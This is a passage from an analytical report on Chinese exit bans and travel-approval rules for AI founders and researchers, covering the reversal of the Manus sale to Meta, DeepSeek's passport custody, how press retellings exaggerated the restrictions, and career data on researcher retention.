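In August, a person close to Manus told the Chinese business magazine Caixin that Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, formerly Sequoia China, had bought the shares back at that price. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) does not say how much each investor paid. Manus' own *A Note to Our Users* (2026) is vaguer. It announces the return to independence and the deletion of some users' data from the day of the sale onwards, which it attributes to regulatory requirements in "specific jurisdictions".

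### Where the founders are now

The bans appear to be over. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift them and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. The plan to undo the sale still needed final approval from regulators led by the NDRC, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026).

Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026), published on 8 October, is the strongest evidence that the authorities followed through. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the restrictions on both men had ended and that Xiao had recently travelled between China and Singapore. He was in Singapore on 28 September, when Manus released version 2.0 of its product. Xiao was therefore unable to leave for roughly five to seven months. The evidence for Ji is weaker, because the sources said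 he was free to travel but the article mentions no trip.

Xiao, Ji and Zhang Tao lead Manus again. Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) reports that the company employs just over a hundred people at its office in Singapore's Tanjong Pagar district and has kept its presence in Japan and San Francisco. In October, the newspaper's sources described Singapore as Manus's overseas headquarters. But all 17 jobs Manus advertised that month were in Beijing, and it is preparing a product for the Chinese market. It is not publicly known where Ji and Zhang spend most of their time.

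### Who owns the company

The investors who bought Manus back have since brought in others. In October its parent company raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, joined by Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The round valued the company at $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid.

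Tencent may be the largest shareholder, but it does not appear to control the company. *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, in the Hong Kong financial daily 信報財經新聞, reported in August that Tencent might buy the largest stake without taking control. Management also planned to take part in the buyback. No full list of shareholders and their stakes is public.

A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that Chinese capital now dominates the ownership. This is plausible, since the named buyers are mostly Chinese firms and none of the accounts lists Benchmark among them. But the newspaper describes IDG as a long-established dollar fund, so some of the money may come from abroad.

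### What the bans achieved

The NDRC could keep Xiao and Ji in China only because they came to Beijing. If they had stayed in Singapore, the government would have needed another way to pressure them. Their reasons for coming are unknown. They may have expected an ordinary regulatory meeting, or feared that refusing would endanger the sale or their relatives and business interests in China.

The bans also did not bring back what was already abroad. The company's staff in Singapore could keep working, and border controls could not retrieve its code. Meta had owned Manus for more than two months by the time of the summons and did not cut off access to its data systems until June. In the five months between the acquisition and the cutoff, Manus engineers could have explained to their new colleagues how they built their agent and which designs had failed. The parties could return the shares and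 delete data, but Meta's engineers would still know anything they had learned.

The NDRC's order prohibiting the deal did more than the exit bans to reverse the sale. Keeping two executives in China did not transfer any shares, and Meta could have continued to own the company without them. After the order, Meta could keep the company only by defying a Chinese regulator.

Still, the bans probably made the order easier to enforce. The NDRC had no obvious way to seize shares in a foreign company from an American owner, so it needed the parties to cooperate. The purchase was less valuable to Meta because the team's chief executive and chief scientist could not leave China. The bans also gave the founders a strong personal reason to help arrange a buyback.

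The timing fits this explanation, since the bans came about a month before the order and the plan to lift them emerged as the separation from Meta neared completion. Regulators also told Manus that its operations would be unaffected once the separation was complete, according to 信報財經新聞. This sequence resembles earlier cases in which the authorities released an executive after somebody else had paid or complied. But the regulators may have wanted both men available for questioning until the review ended, which would have produced much the same timetable. The public evidence is not enough to distinguish the two motives, and officials could easily have had both.

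The outcome also suggests that the government cared more about preventing an American company from owning Manus than about keeping its talent in China. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes Beijing as determined to anchor strategic AI talent and intellectual property within China's own plans. Manus fits that description only in part, because the company is hiring in Beijing again but has kept its Singapore office, and Xiao can travel there. Letting him go would make little sense if the main aim had been to keep his knowledge inside China.

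There is also no public sign that the authorities used the bans to make Xiao or Ji share what they know with a state project. Both went back to running their own company. The case shows that an exit ban can help reverse a sale, but it offers no evidence on whether one can make a researcher useful to a new employer.

### What other founders may learn

Some observers expect the case to discourage founders from moving abroad. The political scientist Dylan Loh said Beijing was sending a clear signal that it would increase scrutiny to prevent leaks of talent, data and capital, according to NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026). Moving its headquarters did not free Manus from Chinese regulators, and Singapore offered it little protection. Singapore's minister for national development, Chee Hong Tat, said it was not for Singapore to decide whether a technology company could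 leave its home country, according to Caixin's *新加坡谈Manus* (2026).

Others conclude that founders should leave sooner. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI, told Semafor that moving to Singapore was meant as a deliberate strategy, "not really intended to be a last minute step". On this view, Manus ran into trouble because it built its product in China and then left in a hurry. A founder who sets up abroad before hiring engineers or developing technology in China gives regulators much less to claim. The bans also give founders already abroad a reason for caution, because attending a meeting in Beijing can leave them unable to exit China for months.

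Both views can be right, because they apply to founders at different stages. A founder with a finished product and a large team in Wuhan has good reason to fear relocating at that stage, but a graduate who has not yet started a company can begin in Singapore. The case may therefore keep some existing companies in China while encouraging future founders to start elsewhere. It is too early to tell which effect is larger.

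The deterrent is probably strongest for foreign buyers. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns in *The Manus Decision* (2026) of significant consequences for American venture funds and companies that invest in technology businesses with Chinese origins. Buyers now have to consider that Beijing may undo a deal months after they have paid. The outcome was less frightening for founders, since Xiao and Ji kept their company and its valuation doubled.

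Most founders who stayed away from China for good would also have to give up visits to family and would find it harder to recruit Chinese engineers or sell to Chinese customers. Xiao, however, travelled between the two countries after the restrictions ended, and he is now recruiting in Beijing.

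## Press reports on DeepSeek, Alibaba and other AI firms

The names of the two Manus founders whom China kept from leaving are public, but reports about restrictions at other Chinese AI companies name no affected employee. Nearly all of these reports go back to five articles that four newsrooms published between February 2025 and September 2026, and all five rely on unnamed sources. Many other outlets have repeated these articles, often with mistakes that make the restrictions look wider or stricter than in the originals.

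### The advice against visiting the United States

The Wall Street Journal published the first of the five reports on 28 February 2025, according to the Reuters summary in the Taipei Times. It cited an unspecified number of "people familiar with the matter". Neither the White House nor the State Council Information Office, the Chinese cabinet's press office, immediately responded to requests for comment.

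Besides leaks and arrests, officials feared that American companies might acquire valuable technology, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. This may be why the advice was aimed at entrepreneurs as well as researchers. Founders, unlike researchers, can sell their companies, as the founders of Manus did ten months later. The advice also covered executives in other strategically sensitive industries, so in early 2025 officials were not yet treating AI as a special case.

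GZERO Media noted that the story came out a few weeks after Xi Jinping met leading figures in AI and urged them to keep a "sense of national duty". Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang may have been acting on that message without a detailed order from above, which would explain why the advice was informal.

Bloomberg has since confirmed part of this account. In 2026 its own sources said that some AI engineers at private firms had for some time been required to report their travel plans to the authorities, which fits the Journal's description of executives who had to report their trips. But Bloomberg cited only the Journal for the central claim that officials told people to stay away from the United States, and the Journal remains the only first-hand source for that claim.

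### Passport custody at DeepSeek

Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu of The Information first reported DeepSeek's travel restrictions on 14 March 2025, two weeks after the Journal's report. They wrote that "in recent weeks" company executives had barred some employees who develop AI models from traveling abroad freely. The restrictions probably began in February or early March, soon after the R1 model made DeepSeek famous. Both reporters had already published exclusives about the company that month, which suggests they had good contacts in or around it.

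NDTV and other outlets that summarised the article wrote that High-Flyer held the passports, but The Verge, in *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports*, wrote that DeepSeek itself had taken them. The two versions differ little in practice, since an employee would have had to ask the same group of companies to return a passport.

The measure covered only some of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees, perhaps a few dozen.

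According to The Information, as quoted by The Verge, the travel restrictions were meant to prevent leaks of "confidential information that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets". The word "could" suggests that the authorities had not classified DeepSeek's methods as state secrets, and that the company was worried they might do so later.

It is not known whether DeepSeek or the state decided to restrict travel. The Information reported that company executives imposed the restrictions. Its three sources, who were familiar with DeepSeek, were well placed to know what executives had told staff but less likely to know what officials had told the executives beforehand. DeepSeek had its own reasons to act, because rivals were keen to hire its researchers, who could easily interview for jobs while abroad. But Zhejiang officials had just been warning AI executives about travel, and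 the company may have collected the passports to satisfy them, even without an order.

Only one outlet appears to have confirmed this episode from its own sources. Its report is credible because two experienced reporters wrote it using three sources, and passport custody is common enough elsewhere in China that the claim is not surprising. It is unclear whether High-Flyer still holds the passports. Bloomberg's 2026 report covers DeepSeek but mentions passport custody only at state-owned enterprises.

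### The screening of DeepSeek's investors

The same article in The Information relied on two other people for its claim about investor screening in Zhejiang. They described officials controlling who gets a meeting, which does not necessarily mean choosing the shareholders. Some retellings suggest a broader power, such as NDTV's statement that the government "plays a direct role in deciding who can invest".

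DeepSeek was not raising outside money then and did not start until 2026. In April of that year, The Information reported, citing four people, that Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest at a valuation above $20 billion. So in its first year, the screening could affect conversations but probably no actual deal. It is unknown whether Zhejiang officials also vetted Tencent and Alibaba.

The screening shows that a provincial government was closely involved with DeepSeek in the same weeks that the company restricted its staff. That makes it more plausible that officials also had a say in the passport restrictions. But the claims about the screening and the passports came from different people, none of whom is known to have connected the two.

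### Travel approval at private firms

Bloomberg's report of 26 May 2026, which ThePrint republished in full as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), describes a measure that clearly comes from the state. People familiar with the matter said that government agencies had already told some start-up founders, researchers and executives that they needed approval to travel abroad. Bloomberg did not say how many of them worked at Alibaba or DeepSeek.

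Some engineers who previously only had to report foreign trips to the authorities must now wait for approval before they travel.

The authorities also choose people in an unusual way. According to Bloomberg's sources, they add individuals to a list based on each person's importance to the country, not on seniority or employer alone. A junior engineer who knows how to keep a large training run stable might be on the list while the engineer's manager is not. Changing jobs would probably not get anyone off it. The method suits a short list better than a long one, because somebody has to understand what each person does and notice when it changes.

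The sources said the plan was not necessarily linked to the Manus affair, although the report came out a month after the order to undo that sale. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

Eight days later, on 3 June, MLex, a news service that covers regulation, published a similar story. It wrote that it "has learned" of the restrictions, which implies its own reporting, but did not describe its sources. It mainly added the name of the issuing authority, the Exit-Entry Administration, probably another name for the National Immigration Administration. Bloomberg's report does not mention any questions put to the police or the immigration authorities, so its journalists may not have known which agency was in charge. Several agencies may also share the work, with one choosing the names and another handling the applications.

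MLex wrote that the authority had "issued" new measures. Strictly, this means a written document exists, but the word could also describe a series of phone calls. MLex is the only source on the issuing authority.

The approval requirement is the best-supported claim about private AI companies. Bloomberg and MLex each reported it as their own finding within about a week, and it fits with the earlier reporting duty. But some of MLex's sources may also have talked to Bloomberg, or may have learned of the rule from Bloomberg's article.

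### Spouses and children

Bloomberg reported on 28 September 2026 that the restrictions had been extended to certain executives' families. Agencies had recently begun to explain the wider restrictions to well-known start-up founders and the heads of companies the government considers strategically important.

The most specific evidence comes from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's account of Bloomberg's report. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several specialists to get approval for their relatives' trips. "Several" could mean fewer than ten families. According to 黃, the sources also expected the authorities to add more people to the list over time, but that expectation is weaker evidence than the instructions already given.

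*愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) reports that restrictions on university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned companies already affected relatives in some cases. The agencies seem to have extended this practice to people in private industry.

星島日報's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026), published two days after Bloomberg's report, quotes its own source, an executive at a well-known mainland AI chip company. The executive said that the company's classified personnel, including the executive, had been under travel restrictions for years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. But the executive said that their spouses and children had so far been unaffected, and that the children could still apply to study abroad.

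The executive's account supports Bloomberg's report in part, confirming that people in the AI industry needed travel approval well before 2026. But classified personnel need approval under the State Secrets Law, so the restrictions may be unrelated to the new list. Bloomberg wrote only about certain executives, so one unaffected family does not disprove its report, though the family's case does show that the rule had not reached every executive in the industry by the end of September. The newspaper reported in its headline that the families of classified personnel need approval, which is the opposite of what its own source described.

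The executive's remark about Hong Kong also shows that, at this company at least, the approval requirement closes a travel route that holding passports alone can leave open.

Bloomberg is the only first-hand source for the rule on families, and the one independent check found a family to which the rule did not apply. Someone in Beijing has probably told a few executives that their relatives must ask permission to travel abroad, but it is too early to say that the rule applies to AI researchers' families in general.

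### How the claims changed in retelling

The table compares what the first report claimed with what a later outlet made of it.

| First report | Original claim | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, March 2025 | Some research and development staff may not travel freely | The Decoder: "employees working on AI models must surrender their passports" |
| The same | DeepSeek has a status "akin to national treasure" | NDTV: Xi Jinping's administration has given it that label |
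| The same | The restrictions began in the weeks before 14 March 2025 | The Next Web, May 2026: they began "earlier this year" |
| Bloomberg, May 2026 | Selected people need approval for trips | The Next Web: top researchers are handing their passports to employers |
| The same | It is unclear how widely the rule applies | The Next Web: the affected group is growing to several thousand researchers |
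| Bloomberg, September 2026 | Relatives of certain executives need approval | Herald Business, a Korean newspaper: the rule extends to the immediate families of those already covered |
| The same | Unnamed sources explain the purpose | 吳: officials explain the purpose |

Several outlets also attributed the company's decision at DeepSeek to the government. ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* attributes the restrictions to the authorities in its headline and adds that High-Flyer "has been compelled" to store the documents. Jain's *China Declares DeepSeek a National Treasure, Imposes Travel Ban on Engineers* attributes the ban to China in the headline but to the company in the first paragraph. The headline of The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* likewise describes China taking strong measures against DeepSeek,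 although in the text High-Flyer takes the passports. These reports might be right about who was behind the decision, but they cite no evidence beyond The Information's article.

Other reports applied the rule to too many people or described a permission requirement as a ban. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* opens by applying the rule to "people working in AI at private firms", which would include junior programmers. The headline of *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, translates as "The top AI experts may not travel abroad", but the article explains that they need permission.

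The date of the DeepSeek episode has also changed in retelling. AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* places it in December 2025 and gives Bloomberg as its primary source, although Bloomberg's article does not mention the episode. Such errors matter to anyone studying the effects of the restrictions. If DeepSeek collected passports in March 2025, its researchers had lived with the policy for more than a year before Bloomberg's first report. A December date would suggest that the controls spread from one company to a whole industry within five months.

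The Next Web probably made its errors by merging two articles into a report of a new wave of passport surrenders. Bloomberg mentioned that state-owned enterprises hold executives' passports, and The Information had reported the same practice at DeepSeek a year earlier. The Next Web also wrote that companies sometimes present the arrangement as corporate policy and sometimes as government guidance. This may well be true, but it is not in Bloomberg's article, and The Next Web named no other source.

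NDTV made one report look like two independent ones. It cited The Information on the passports and a reporter at The Verge for "three unnamed sources" on the purpose of the restrictions, but The Verge was quoting The Information's three sources.

Some short accounts were accurate. 정 (2026), in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*, summarised the September report in a few paragraphs and kept the point that it concerned some executives' relatives. Nusca likewise told Fortune's readers that it was unclear how the authorities chose people. But most of the errors exaggerate the number of people affected, the strictness of the rules and the role of the state, so someone relying on the coverage as a whole would overestimate the restrictions.

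### Company silence and conference travel

Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba appears to have publicly confirmed or denied any of the reports, and there is no known foreign ministry statement about travel approval for AI researchers. A company that confirmed the rule would annoy the officials who chose not to publish it, and might put off graduates it wanted to hire. If it denied a true report, its own staff would know the denial was false. A false report would be easier to deny, and Alibaba would have added reason to do so because the report might worry its foreign shareholders. The companies' silence is therefore slightly more likely if the reports are true, but it is weak evidence because companies in China often ignore political questions whatever the facts.

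If a DeepSeek engineer spoke at a conference abroad, that would not disprove any of the original reports, because the engineer might have had permission to travel or might never have been on the list. It would contradict only the exaggerated versions, in which nobody at these companies can leave.

A researcher's absence from a conference abroad is just as ambiguous. The researcher may have stayed home because an American consulate refused a visa, the company wanted to save money or a co-author at a foreign university agreed to present the paper. Liang Wenfeng's decision not to attend the Paris summit in February 2025 is also ambiguous, and it came before the first report of any restriction at DeepSeek.

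Comparisons between groups would be more informative, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, will soon offer a good opportunity to make them. It opens on 6 December 2026, with its main meeting in Sydney and official satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). The 2025 travel advice covered all three host countries.

If authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba attend in Sydney and Paris but not in Atlanta, American visa policy or the old advice about the United States would be enough to explain their absence. If they miss all three while their co-authors at Chinese universities attend, restrictions specific to the companies would be a more likely cause. The comparison would still be imperfect, because universities have their own approval rules and companies send fewer people when they are busy. It would also need a list of who presented each paper in person, since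 the printed programme shows only who wrote it.

Comparing who presented papers in different years could make the test stronger. If senior authors presented most of a company's papers abroad in 2024, and interns or outside collaborators presented most of them in 2026, that would fit a rule aimed at important individuals, because the authorities would have little reason to put an intern on the list. A count of attendees from each company would not show this change.

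### How many people need approval, and how often agencies refuse

None of the reports gives the number of people on the list. DeepSeek's size sets an upper limit for the March 2025 restrictions, but the later rules have no similar limit because Bloomberg could not establish how far they extended across the industry or which roles the authorities might add. The Next Web's figure of several thousand is not based on a count. It may be a fair guess at how many people in China do advanced AI research, but Bloomberg's sources said that only some people in that group were selected.

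The sources may not know how many people are restricted. Agencies seem to inform people individually, so a founder who has received a call knows about their own case and perhaps a few friends' cases. Only an official who manages the list could count everyone on it, and that official would take a serious risk by talking to a foreign journalist.

Even less is known about refusals. Neither Bloomberg's May report nor the accounts of its September report mention anyone whom the authorities had turned down. The effect of the rule depends heavily on how often agencies refuse requests. Suppose 300 people are on the list and each wants to make two foreign trips a year. If agencies refuse 2% of requests, they stop 12 trips, and the rule is mostly a way of keeping track of people. If they refuse half, they stop 300 trips, and for many of those researchers the requirement comes close to an exit ban.

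A low refusal rate could also be misleading. Researchers who expect a refusal may not apply, particularly if they think a request to visit San Francisco would make officials suspicious. An agency can also prevent a trip without formally refusing it, by leaving the application undecided until the conference is over. And officials might approve nearly every trip to Singapore while refusing most trips to the United States, in which case the overall rate would not be accurate for either destination.

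A written notice or a refusal letter would settle some of these questions, but none has become public. The best witnesses would be researchers who were on the list and have since moved abroad, but none is known to have spoken under their own name. Those with family in China have good reason not to, because their relatives may now need permission to travel as well.

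## Career data on whether AI researchers stay in China

Researchers list their employers on their papers, so anyone can track large groups of them between institutions without relying on anonymous sources. These records suggest that, before the first reports of travel restrictions in early 2025, China was already keeping most of the AI researchers it educated. They are much less informative about what has happened since.

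### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), from Stanford University's Hoover Institution, is the most detailed study of a single Chinese lab. Zegart and Johnston listed the 223 people credited on five papers that DeepSeek released from January 2024 to early 2025, then looked up each person in OpenAlex, a free catalogue that records where authors worked when they published. They collected the data in February 2025, at about the time some DeepSeek staff lost the use of their passports, so the results describe a workforce that formed without that restriction.

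They found affiliations for 201 of the authors. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever listed Chinese institutions. Another 49 had listed an American one at some point, 31 of them for a single year. In 2025, 171 of the 201 had an affiliation in China.

Some of the foreign affiliations are probably wrong. The current American employers in the data include a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company in New Jersey, which are unlikely to employ people who build language models in Hangzhou. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is listed among the researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he is not known to have worked in the US. Wang Bingxuan is listed among those who stayed in America, but left DeepSeek for Tencent in late 2025, according to *DeepSeek无人创业* (2026), an article from the Chinese investment news site PEdaily.

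OpenAlex has probably merged people who share a name, which is common when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. Merging can only add countries to a career, so these errors make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are. The Economist looked at degrees instead and found that none of the core contributors to R1 had one from outside China. OpenAlex can also make staff look less international than they are, because it doesn't show a master's degree abroad if the student published nothing there.

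About a quarter of the people credited on the paper for DeepSeek's V3 model worked in data labelling, business or compliance rather than research.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that adds two papers, from December 2025 and April 2026, and raises the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had only Chinese ones, a share that barely changed from the first study. But the update has no affiliation for 85 authors, about 24%, compared with 10% a year earlier. If all 85 had spent their careers in China, the share would be 65%, and if none had, it would be 41%. The true share is probably closer to 65%, because the first study's authors without affiliations had published very little and were likely recent graduates with little time to have worked abroad.

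Authorship is also a poor guide to who still works at the lab. Zegart and Johnston found 31 people credited on all five early papers, and the update found 31 on all seven. Unless the update's stricter inclusion rule changed the count, these must be the same people. At least four had taken jobs elsewhere by the end of April 2026. DeepSeek evidently credits people who have left, so a researcher could move to California and still count as a DeepSeek author.

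Everyone in the sample had already chosen to work for DeepSeek. The study therefore shows that a leading lab could staff itself mainly with people trained in China, but it can't show how many of them would otherwise have gone abroad.

### Chinese researchers in the United States

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) starts from 675 authors of papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2019. Of these, 100 had an undergraduate degree from China and worked or studied at an American institution. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

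The ten who left for China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

The sample is small, so the true share of such researchers who moved to China could plausibly be from about 5% to 17%. It also covers only people who were already successful in America by 2019. Younger researchers may be more willing to leave, because fewer of them have permanent jobs or children in American schools. But the result fits an older one. Through 2018, nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years, according to a Georgetown University study cited in The New York Times' *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*

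Exit controls cannot stop the many researchers who have already left China. The Economist found that about 35% of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions in 2025 had a Chinese undergraduate degree.

### Counts of conference authors

The Economist drew a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and traced the education of their nearly 4,000 authors. It used the same method as an earlier study by MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank, so the results are comparable with those for 2019 and 2022.

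| Group of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a Chinese undergraduate degree who remained in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |
| Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees who had returned to China | 12% | Not given | 28% |

The second row and Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that only 10% went back seem to conflict, but both can be right. The Economist compared different people in each year, many of whom had not begun their careers in 2019.

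Both rows probably overstate how many researchers China keeps. The Economist points out that Chinese scientists often need top conference papers for promotion, while many of America's best researchers work in secretive company labs. A Chinese graduate who joins OpenAI may stop publishing and drop out of the sample, while one who becomes a professor in Beijing will stay in it. This bias may also have grown as American labs became more secretive, so part of the increase may not be real.

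AI World analysed every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main hubs. Counting institutions cannot replace career data because it does not show where an author studied or used to work.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers the movement of AI authors and inventors, but the data come from Zeki, a company that identifies talent only outside China, so they cannot measure retention in China. They suggest that the United States has become less attractive. The country's net gain of top AI authors and inventors, measured as a 12-month average, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The drop could reflect fewer arrivals, more departures, or both.

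### The baseline before the restrictions

China's retention rate rose 35 percentage points between 2019 and 2025, with about 25 of those points coming before the end of 2022. Most of the remaining rise also came before the restrictions, because authors submitted their papers for NeurIPS 2025 that May, only two or three months after the first reports of restrictions. Exit controls on private AI companies therefore cannot explain the rise. If the rate is 70% in 2027, no more than a small part of it should be credited to the controls.

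Some controls existed before 2025. Many NeurIPS authors work at Chinese universities, which have long required approval for foreign trips. Covid restrictions also made it harder to go abroad from 2020 to 2022, which may have raised the 2022 figure. But the share who stayed kept rising after China reopened its borders in 2023.

India is a useful comparison because it does not restrict AI researchers' travel as China does. According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, nearly all Indian researchers in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, while a fifth of those in the 2022 sample had stayed. Among top AI researchers of all nationalities, the share working outside their home country fell by 13 percentage points, to 42%. At least some of the increase in Chinese researchers staying home probably has the same causes as this wider trend.

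The more researchers who would stay in China anyway, the fewer exit controls can keep there. If 95 of every 100 researchers at a lab would stay without controls, even a perfect system could keep only five more. Those five could still matter a great deal to the state if they include the people who run the lab's largest training runs. But none of these studies measured how many employees of Chinese AI companies moved abroad each year before 2025, so the actual number who would leave could be much higher or lower than five in 100.

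### Other reasons to stay

Pay at Chinese labs has risen quickly. A recruiter told the Chinese technology site Tech Planet that many core staff at DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance's Seed team, which builds the company's main AI models, earn over 10 million yuan a year in cash and options within three to five years of graduating. The top packages reach 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million, according to Tech Planet's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026). Recruiters benefit when employers believe salaries are rising, so the typical figure may be lower.

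Stock options may discourage people from leaving even more than salaries do. PEdaily reports that DeepSeek has given options to important and long-serving employees. The company has only a few hundred staff and a valuation above 500 billion yuan, and it may list in Shanghai as early as 2027. The terms of the options are not public, but options usually lose some or all of their value if the employee leaves early. An engineer with a large grant would have a strong reason to stay in Hangzhou until the listing, even if they still had their passport.

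The timing makes it hard to separate the effect of options from that of the travel rules. PEdaily noted that news of departures from DeepSeek became rare after April 2026, when the company released V4 and began raising money. Bloomberg reported the travel-approval requirement in May. Options are the better explanation for the change, since most of the people who left earlier had gone to other Chinese employers and did not need permission to travel.

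Conditions in the United States also push people towards China. Since 2018, Chinese students have faced long visa delays and proposals to ban them. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the government had racially profiled them. ICAS's *Coming Home* reports another survey in which 72% of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to China.

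Surveys of intentions exaggerate how many people will leave. ICAS contrasts a recent survey of students' plans, which were roughly split between staying in America and returning to China, with an actual stay rate of 87% a decade earlier. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many of those who considered leaving will find a job they like and stay.

Researchers who had recently returned to China told The Economist that a strong job market, interesting work and being near family outweighed the long hours. None of these studies measured national pride, but it may matter too, especially since DeepSeek's success showed that a researcher could become famous without working for an American company.

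### Leaving the company but not the country

Retention in China can be high even when individual labs lose many of their best people. Tech Planet counted more than 100 moves by senior AI staff at large Chinese technology companies and leading start-ups over the past year. Nearly 70 people left ByteDance's Seed team, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). A recruiter quoted in 徐's *AI人才3次大迁徙* (2026) described three waves of such moves in three and a half years, beginning with a rush to hire from Baidu.

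The table lists the best-known departures from DeepSeek, as PEdaily reported them, and from Alibaba's Qwen team, as reported by Tech Planet.

| Researcher | Left | Next position | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | DeepSeek | Head of Xiaomi's MiMo AI lab | November 2025 |
| Wang Bingxuan | DeepSeek | Tencent's Hunyuan model team | Late 2025 |
| Ruan Chong | DeepSeek | Chief scientist at DeepRoute, a self-driving company | January 2026 |
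| Guo Daya | DeepSeek | One of the leaders of agent research at ByteDance Seed | April 2026 |
| Lin Junyang | Qwen, as technical lead | Founder of Pragmatik Labs in Shanghai | 2026 |
| Yu Bowen | Qwen, as head of post-training | Not reported | 2026 |

All four DeepSeek researchers were among the 31 who had worked on every one of its early papers, so the company lost at least 13% of that group in about six months. Everyone in the table whose next employer is known went to a company in China, so border controls could not have prevented those moves.

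This does not prove that nobody went abroad. Chinese business journalists closely follow hiring by Tencent and ByteDance, and recruiters earn fees on those moves. A researcher who joined a lab in London might attract less attention, and one who had evaded a travel restriction would want to avoid attention altogether.

DeepSeek still seems to keep its staff better than most of its rivals. A recruiter told Tech Planet that the teams at DeepSeek and Moonshot were relatively stable, and that the first core member of DeepSeek to leave and start a company had done so only recently. PEdaily attributes DeepSeek's stability partly to a flat organisation with little overtime. Liang also told investors that he considered the team's stability a core interest, which gives them a reason not to lure his engineers into new start-ups.

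Such moves have spread the people who built R1 across at least five companies, which would make it harder for the state to gather them for a national project. But researchers who leave also take unwritten knowledge to other Chinese labs, so the country becomes less dependent on any one lab.

### Possible costs of the restrictions

Exit controls could reduce the number of talented people in China if they discourage researchers abroad from returning. A Chinese researcher at Google who takes a job at DeepSeek might later need permission to visit former colleagues, or to see a child at an American university. The controls have reportedly been extended to relatives, which gives researchers abroad another reason not to return.

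So far this harm is only a prediction. The share of foreign-trained authors who had returned was still rising in 2025, though most of them must have decided to return before any restrictions began. Chinese companies were still recruiting abroad that December. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes booths at NeurIPS where ByteDance, Ant Group, Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and others looked for graduates willing to return to China. A doctoral student at the University of Texas estimated that 30% of the AI researchers around them did so.

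There is a little evidence from 2026. In May, DeepSeek hired an engineer who had worked at the American trading firm Jane Street (Chow, 2026, *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team*). In June, *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reported that a growing number of AI researchers were returning to China. These accounts make a sudden collapse in returns unlikely, but they appeared within weeks of Bloomberg's report on travel approval and months before the rule for relatives became public. Articles about returnees also leave out people who turned down offers.

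Because the travel-approval list reportedly targets important people, students who want to keep the option of working abroad might respond by leaving before they become valuable. In the data up to 2025, however, about three-fifths of the NeurIPS authors who began their studies in China had continued them there. No published figures cover students who applied to foreign universities after the 2026 reports, and American visa policy will also affect any such figures.

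Founders might also set up their companies abroad from the beginning. Manus's difficulties give them a reason to, and some observers expect it, but nobody has published a count of new AI companies by founders' nationality and place of registration. The location of a company's first ten employees would be more informative than where its parent is registered, because many Chinese start-ups have long used a Cayman Islands parent for tax and fundraising reasons while all their engineers worked in Beijing.

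Lost contact with foreign colleagues is the easiest harm to measure. Researchers could compare how often DeepSeek or Alibaba employees wrote papers with people at foreign institutions before and after 2025. A decline would be hard to attribute to the restrictions, though, because American universities have also become wary of Chinese partners. Some contact has survived, since Taobao's recruiters were at NeurIPS nine months after officials advised AI executives to avoid the United States. However, recruiters are less likely than senior researchers to be on the government's list, and brief conversations at a conference don't replace a year of joint work.

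### The comparison that would isolate the effect

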